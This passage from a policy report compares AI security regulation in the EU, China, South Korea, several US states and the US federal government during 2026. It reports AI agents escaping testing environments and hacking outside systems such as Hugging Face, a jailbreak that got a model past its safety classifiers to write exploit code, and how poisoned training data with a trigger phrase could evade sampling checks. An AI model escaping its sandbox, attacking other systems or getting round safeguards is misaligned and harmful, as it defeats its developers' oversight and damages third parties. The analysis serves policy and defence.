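| Article 15, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Not yet in application |
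| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | In application, but the Act's fines begin in December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, most other duties | 11 December 2027 | Not yet in application |

Article 55 is therefore the only one of these security duties that can currently lead to a fine under either law. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

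The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen later said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

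The first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of their testing environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models (announced on the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page).

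By 6 December the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. The EU has not yet fined any company under the rules for general-purpose models.

These cases are mainly about safety, because no outsider stole a model or tampered with it. But the code's security measures are relevant because they treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. Developers are supposed to use sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to stop a model from copying itself out or sabotaging their systems.

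The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may help the Commission. However, neither company seems to have meant to test its agents on other organisations' computers. The defence would be weaker for any model that was already on sale.

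This dispute matters for model weights too, because a thief can copy them before the model goes on the market. If the exemption is as broad as some lawyers think, a developer could argue that Article 55 does not yet apply to a model it is still testing. The Commission can answer that the duties cover a model's whole lifecycle, including training, but no court has decided the question.

### Criticism and replies

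Companies complain that they must pay to comply with the law before anyone can tell them what it requires. A firm that designs its own security tests may have to repeat the work when a standard appears. Small firms, which already face the highest relative costs, also have fewer lawyers and engineers to interpret phrases such as "where appropriate".

The delay answers much of this complaint for high-risk systems. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form for their technical documents. Defenders of the law can add that Article 15 already lists the main attacks, so firms can start keeping records of their data and testing their models without a standard. Much of this work would probably remain useful. But the delay means that people who apply for jobs or loans will have to wait until the end of 2027 for protection originally due in August 2026, and the standards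 could be late again.

Critics of enforcement make the opposite complaint, that the EU is too weak to control frontier developers. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, objected that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes his criticism and adds that only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their national contact points by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. These delays will mainly affect the rules for high-risk AI systems, which national authorities have to enforce.

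The AI Office is also small. Of its 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. CSIS's count in May 2026 implies about 18 models above the EU's compute threshold, so the unit has roughly two people per model. Each developer may have hundreds of engineers on a single model. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

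Supporters can reply that staff numbers matter less when an office can make companies do much of the work. The AI Office can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and request access to it, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a company that refuses to provide information or access. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that the office has a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers, who could report weak model security that no outsider would notice.

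It is also early to judge the AI Office's enforcement. Christoph compares the office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the main duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. On that schedule, a case opened in December 2026 would end around December 2028, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

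The Commission can change a company's behaviour without waiting to impose a fine. If a developer offers to fix a systemic risk during an AI Office examination, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This could be much faster than a fine, and an agreement to isolate test systems properly would do more for security than a penalty years later. The approach would depend on the AI Office knowing enough about the developer's systems to tell a good offer from a weak one.

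## Binding law in China, South Korea and US states

In China, a provider must file a security assessment with the authorities before it opens a chatbot to the public, whereas a developer in the EU can release a general-purpose model without the AI Office's permission. South Korea has one framework act for the whole economy and a decree that sets out the details. California, New York and Illinois require large developers by law to publish their own safety rules, and the state can punish developers that break the rules they published.

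### How a Chinese chatbot reaches the public

China has no general AI law. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* lists three overlapping regulations, which cover recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" such as deepfakes, and generative AI. Separate rules require security assessments of online services that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads AI regulation and usually issues its rules jointly with other ministries.

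The generative AI measures of 2023 are the most important of these for chatbots. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang say they focus on services for the public, and especially on content safety and security. A company that is still developing a model or uses one only internally does not have to file under them.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, applies to companies that offer chatbots to the public in China. If a company builds its chatbot on another company's model, that model must already be on file with the authorities. This requirement makes it very hard to build a public chatbot on a foreign model.

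The company then assesses its training data, model and safeguards against the standard, or hires an outside assessor to do so. For each provision, it records whether it conforms and attaches evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for legal compliance must all sign the report.

Next, the company submits the report to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there review it and may ask the chatbot their own questions before sending the file to the national office. The company can launch once the CAC accepts the filing. It must also file details of its algorithm and repeat the assessment internally after important updates to the model.

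Chinese law treats this as a filing rather than a licence, but the difference is small for a company that can't launch without it. Local regulators have taken action against unfiled services, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The 2023 measures mostly rely on penalties in other laws, but officials can also order a company to suspend a service, which probably threatens a popular chatbot more than a fine would.

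The standard has no penalties of its own, but a company needs an assessment under it to complete the filing. A company can depart from a provision if it proves that another measure works equally well, or if it explains how it will comply later. An assessment report can therefore conclude that the company only partially meets the requirements. The standard doesn't specify whether officials should then refuse the filing, which leaves them a lot of discretion.

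### What the Chinese assessment tests

Most of the measurable tests are about content. The table shows the pass marks in the 2024 text. A national standard built on that text in 2025.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | At least 98% free of the listed risks |
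| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

Eight of the 31 listed risks are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement, or violations of people's rights, such as invasion of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine.

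The limit on refusals stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every political subject. The questions the chatbot should answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes. But the company writes the questions itself, so a lenient set could make a poor model look better.

The cybersecurity provisions require the company to keep its training systems separate from those that run the service, monitor inputs for attacks, check open-source software for vulnerabilities, and keep backups. The company must also assess its supply of chips, software and computing power, particularly whether that supply will continue. CSET's translators note that the October 2023 draft did not include this assessment.

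None of the cybersecurity provisions has a pass mark like those for content, and there is no specific rule on protecting model weights from theft. TC260 also tells companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons. But these dangers aren't named among the 31 risks, so a company can pass the tests without examining them.

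The data checks are also much better at finding forbidden text than sabotage. An attacker might plant 500 documents in a training set of 100 million to make the finished model misbehave whenever it reads a certain phrase. A random sample of 4,000 documents would have only about a 2% chance of including a planted one.

The software check would cover 10 million documents, including about 50 of the planted ones. It might miss them, because it searches for the listed risks and the planted documents may look harmless. Even if it flagged all 50, the data could still pass, because a 98% pass mark allows 200,000 bad documents in the sample. The test questions wouldn't reveal the problem either, unless one of them contained the phrase.

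### What China added in 2026

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to encouraging the use of AI in cybersecurity, according to the Library of Congress's *China* (2026). National Law Review's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025) adds that the amendments cover ethical guidelines, risk monitoring and security oversight.

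The introduction to the English translation of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (National People's Congress, 2025) presents improving the security of AI programs as one of the aims of the new language. But Article 20 sets out tasks for the state, places no new duty on AI companies, and is mainly a legal basis for later rules.

The higher fines will probably affect companies sooner. An ordinary network operator that neglects its cybersecurity duties can now be fined up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000), up from 100,000 yuan, if the result is as serious as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan. A chatbot company that lets an intruder copy millions of conversations could therefore face a fine of up to twenty times the previous maximum.

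The law also now applies to anyone abroad who endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas it previously applied to foreign attackers only if they targeted critical infrastructure. According to the Library of Congress, the authorities can impose sanctions, such as freezing assets, if the consequences are grave. A foreign thief who stole weights from a Chinese laboratory might now come under the law even if the laboratory was not critical infrastructure, though the thief would be no easier to catch.

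In April, China's industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules on ethics reviews. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before the work proceeds, and experts must also review some high-risk projects. Concordia AI (2026), in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, notes that the draft required committees only "where conditions permit". These reviews start much earlier than the CAC filing, but an ethics committee is unlikely to search training data for sabotage.

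The CAC and four other agencies also finished their rules on AI companions that month, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners. The agencies softened other parts of the draft, such as a requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal. Providers must still intervene in these cases and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The process took about seven months from the first draft, much less time than the EU's AI Act, which covers a far broader subject.

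Chinese authorities have put newer security concerns into guidance first. TC260, a standards committee, wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the CAC's direction and published it in September 2026, with an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. In the preface, the committee warns of automated cyberattacks and of models that improve themselves faster than people can control. The previous version contained more than 30 measures, including ways to restore an earlier version of a model and checks on outside tools, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework is not law, but TC260 also writes the standards that companies use for their filings. It has proposed eight standards on agents, and Concordia AI reports that six are priorities for the next year or two.

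In October, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. DeepSeek and MiniMax then completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article. The proposed controls would restrict who receives a model's weights, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The controls resemble a security rule, but they apply to companies that transfer weights on purpose and would not prevent theft.

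China may yet pass a general AI law. In April, two articles in state media argued that it was too early for one, while legal scholars at Nanjing University published the third academic proposal. On 3 November, an official of the state planning agency said the government was speeding up AI legislation and would create safety standards for a system's whole life. *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (Phoenix AI Research Institute, 2026) reported that the official also wanted developers and operators to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods and sector-specific "sandboxes" for testing new systems under supervision.

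### South Korea: one act, with fines on hold

South Korea chose what Prabhakar and colleagues call a comprehensive AI statute, alongside policies to develop the industry. Its AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Many of the details are in a presidential decree, which the government can revise without asking the National Assembly to amend the Act.

Companies whose models exceed a very high threshold of training compute have the heaviest safety duties. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

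Other duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes many systems used in healthcare, recruitment, lending and nuclear power. A company that provides such a system needs a risk management plan, human oversight, measures to protect users, and records of what it has done. It must also be able to explain the system's results as far as technically possible.

Unlike Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, the Act does not list the attacks that a company must withstand. A developer that left its weights on an unprotected server could hardly claim to have managed its risks well, but to argue this the ministry would have to rely on the Act's general wording and the ministry's own guidelines.

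The Act exempts AI used solely for national defence or national security, and the decree specifies which uses qualify. A company that sells a system to both the army and hospitals still has duties to the hospitals, because the system isn't used solely for defence. A system built only for military intelligence is exempt, although it would probably interest foreign spies more than a recruitment tool would. The armed forces have their own security rules, but outsiders can't easily compare them with the Act.

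The highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. If a developer fails to assess its model's risks, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct or stop the violation, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry can act more directly against a company that doesn't tell users they are dealing with AI, or a large foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in Korea. A frontier developer would hardly notice the fine, so the order is the more serious threat.

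Even these fines are on hold. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious rights violations. The government finished the decree shortly before the Act took effect, so companies had little time to prepare.

South Korea has delayed fines, whereas the EU postponed the duties themselves for high-risk systems. The South Korean duties already apply, so a hospital can ask a supplier to show that it complies, and a supplier that doesn't comply is breaking the law even though nobody will fine it yet.

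### What California dropped after the veto

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, was much stricter than the laws that followed. While the bill awaited the governor's signature, *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) called it arguably the strictest AI regulation. By then it had gone through ten major revisions since Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024.

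The bill would have required developers to take reasonable cybersecurity measures that accounted for sophisticated attackers before they started training a model. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and required an outside audit every year. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

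Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. The bill would have imposed strict rules on large models doing harmless work but none on small, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security".

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not solve that problem, because it still relies on training compute and revenue. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a serious risk. Legislators removed that provision, which CSIS thinks might have addressed the governor's concern.

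Industry opposition therefore explains the dropped requirements better than the veto message does. It also led to the removal of compulsory outside evaluations from SB 53. The expert report that Newsom commissioned had favoured such evaluations, along with the whistleblower protection that SB 53 kept.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
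| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used them | Optional, as in California | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| Duties on operators of computing clusters | Yes | No | No | No |
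| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

SB 1047 would have required reasonable protection against intruders, and a court could have decided what was reasonable. SB 53 instead holds a large developer to the protections in its own published framework. A company that never promised to encrypt its weights may not break the law by leaving them unencrypted, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague.

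An advantage of SB 53 over a fixed standard is that a developer can improve its defences without waiting for legislators. Customers and researchers can also compare the published frameworks. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of risks from internal use of its models.

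### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents from January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator, which has experience inspecting companies, will oversee the law.

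New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from the bill. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, because such protection imposes little burden and can help reveal risks early. Long before anyone copies a model's weights, for example, an engineer may know that too many people have the access to do so.

Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law's value will depend on how much access the auditors get and how willing they are to criticise the companies that pay them.

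### What officials can detect before release

Chinese officials receive the most information before a service launches. If a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to one test question in five, the company should discover this in its assessment, and the CAC can keep the chatbot off the market. No official in the three American states has this power over a new model. South Korea's ministry receives risk assessments from developers of the largest models, but the AI Basic Act does not require them to wait for its approval.

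For severe risks, the American laws require more useful assessments. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could pass the Chinese content tests, because they don't measure that ability. A developer covered by SB 53 has to assess whether its model could contribute to a catastrophic cyberattack. But California's officials may see the results only when the public does, and they rely on the developer to test the model properly.

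Neither approach is good at finding a hidden weakness that an attacker planted during training. Chinese officials can read where the data came from, and American officials can read how a developer manages its risks. They can't rule out sabotage from either document, because someone still has to find the input that triggers the weakness.

Weights can also be stolen before a company has a product to file or release. China's cybersecurity law still applies then, but the CAC's assessment of the chatbot comes too late. California's SB 53 covers unreleased weights, and the summaries of internal risks may alert the state to a problem. Yet the law counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Until then, SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft.

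After release, officials depend mainly on complaints, investigations and reports. Chinese providers must have staff to monitor their services and a way for the public to complain. Chinese regulators have also punished companies for faults visible to any user. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for breaking rules on labelling AI-generated content.

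American officials will learn about some serious incidents directly from developers. But Schwab and colleagues cite a study by Gomez and others that found important gaps in SB 53. Developers don't have to report near misses, and nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to report. If attackers almost reached a company's model weights five times in a year, California officials might not hear about any of the attempts.

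An Illinois auditor could find those attempts in the company's logs even if no one had been hurt. The audit would often come too late for a particular model, since a developer that releases a model every two months would release six between yearly audits. But a company usually protects many of its models with the same access controls, so fixing a fault in those controls would also protect future models.

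## The US federal government in 2026: voluntary policy and emergency controls

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws against the wishes of the federal government. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump discarded the Biden administration's AI policies soon after returning to office in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan that July called for removing onerous regulation. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

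The administration then tried other ways to override the states. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied it to federal grants. A month later the Department of Justice formed a task force solely to challenge such laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court. In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, has a section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development.

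The Action Plan made an exception for security. It warned that malicious actors could misuse or steal advanced AI, and it called for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. But CSIS found few details of how the administration planned to do this. When a model alarmed officials in 2026, they had no settled procedure for reviewing it.

### Mythos and the argument over mandatory review

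In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

The White House then briefly considered reviewing such models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an executive order that would let developers release them only after they had been "proven safe". In early May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation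 first.

Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model and warn the developer, but the developer decides whether to release it. If review were mandatory, officials could keep the model off the market.

The executive order on AI that Trump signed on 2 June made participation voluntary. He had postponed signing a similar policy in May because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported. The June order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

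Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's view that the shorter period was a victory for the AI industry. A practical argument for it is that a developer that releases a model every two months would have the next one ready before a 90-day review of the last had ended. But 30 days gives testers less time to find weaknesses, and a power company less time to repair software that the new model might help someone attack.

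The order also set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cybersecurity and called for classified tests of what models can do, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials had until August to create standard benchmarks, but they faced their first emergency ten days after Trump signed the order.

### The June 12 letter

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

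Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safeguards used classifiers, smaller AI systems that watched for potentially harmful cybersecurity work and blocked it. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. Someone who found a minor way past the classifiers would usually reach only material within that margin, which was unlikely to be dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. About a day later, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, according to Rasser's article *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*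 (2026), published on a national security website.

Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

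A jailbreak is an attack on a model's safeguards, so this was an AI security problem even in the strict sense. But a restriction by nationality was poorly suited to the problem, because the letter did not bar Americans, and an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations using it for defence.

Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If Anthropic is right, taking Fable 5 offline did almost nothing to hinder attackers. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Rasser noted in July that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. Officials could also reasonably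 have feared that one jailbreak would lead to worse ones while they waited for a full analysis.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks ordinary coding and debugging more often. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. In a letter, Lutnick cited "significant progress", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

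Lutnick wrote on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). This sounds like a licensing decision, although Trump had just made review voluntary.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It asks four questions:

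- How far does the jailbreak take the user beyond existing tools?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things, and probably low on the second too. The government might have scored it differently, but with an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have identified where they disagreed before anyone switched off a model.

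### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports". Under these rules, if an American engineer shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in Boston, this counts as an export to the colleague's country.

It is unsettled whether this applies to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers. If a user in Lyon sends Fable 5 a question, a server in Virginia might run the model and send back text, but not the model's weights or source code. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis which points out that the software never leaves the country when foreign users access models on American servers. The case for calling it an export would be much stronger if the user could download the weights.

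The government could reply that an answer can itself contain controlled technology, such as a working tool for breaking into computers. That might justify controls on such answers, but it is a weaker argument for requiring a licence before a foreigner can ask Fable 5 to correct an essay.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the first legal challenge on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide the question in this case.

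Other companies still have to plan for the possibility that giving foreign users access to a hosted model counts as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If access is an export, the government can cut off foreign users at very short notice. Otherwise, officials may lack an obvious legal power to act quickly against a model that really is dangerous.

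### Requests and a private framework

In late June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. The request had no legal force, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to agree. Axios described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

On 4 August the White House met AI companies to go through a draft framework, again voluntary, for vetting frontier models before release. It had no plans to publish the framework, and only companies that might take part would know the details, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy with the secrecy.

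It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass, and some questions might help an attacker. But the government could publish the procedure without revealing the questions, including who does the testing, how long it takes and what happens when a model does badly. A small developer could then prepare, and customers and other governments would have some idea of what it means for a model to have been tested.

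### The July break-in and the September accord

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also reached outside systems during tests. Controls on customers could not have prevented these incidents, because they happened during the developers' own testing. A government review just before release might have come too late.

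Lawsuits against OpenAI followed the attack. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action under California's law on computer access. California itself sued in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

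The federal government again chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a short document at the White House. News reports call it either the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" or the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, for which Elon Musk signed. Later White House statements list SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI.

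Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls should monitor what the models can do, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and ensure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment of the controls.
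- An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them.

The board committee could matter most. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives would find it harder to ignore a warning that had also gone to independent directors, but the directors would still have to be willing to overrule the executives, which might mean delaying a product.

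The accord is mostly about safety. The wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) covers what models might do to others. None of the four layers mentions protecting model weights from theft, so a company could meet all four and still guard its weights badly.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, but it may have a little force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an independent audit it never had might face such action. Trump did not mention the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, but in October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic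 and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

### Deadlines for safety teams and auditors

The accord had no dates. The White House's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, agreed some with the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

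| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

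The dates make the accord easier to check, because by New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask a company whether it has an auditor and who it is. But the pledges remain voluntary, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because each company will hire an auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. The auditor could use that time to criticise weak standards before the company adopts them. Otherwise, the auditor may only confirm that the company follows rules it wrote for itself. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The accord could produce audits earlier, but it has no penalty for a company that refuses.

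### Voluntary access or a statutory reviewer

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. CAISI had agreements with three more developers about a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and the accord did not have to wait for Congress. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made an earlier House report's proposals on AI obsolete, which suggests that a statute might also become outdated quickly.

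Voluntary policy also leaves the work with the people who know the models best. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex systems. The June episode partly supports this, because Anthropic's engineers trained the new classifier. But Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, so outsiders were useful too. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions unanswered.

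The chief executives of two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called the accord a start. After the June shutdown, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers, with a transparent and durable process for government involvement in releases. Such rules could also benefit Anthropic, because large developers may cope with them more easily than smaller competitors.

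Critics want Congress to create that process. Rasser proposes a statutory agency to review AI security, with its own emergency powers and a way for allies to recognise one another's reviews. Its remedies would be proportionate. In June, for example, it might have ordered Anthropic to block a wider range of cybersecurity requests until the new classifier was ready, and left the rest of Fable 5 online. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the executive should be able to restrict a model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosures and access to the courts when that happens. It also suggests that Congress might be able to override the restriction.

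Rasser argues that the existing arrangement is already open to capture by companies and misuse by politicians, the usual objections to such an agency. In June the government acted within about a day on one company's claims about another company's product. Relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how its models could be used. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official who is now a vice chair of the AI task force, publicly called Amodei "a liar". These events do not prove that the June letter was retaliation, and Rasser's argument does not depend on whether it was.

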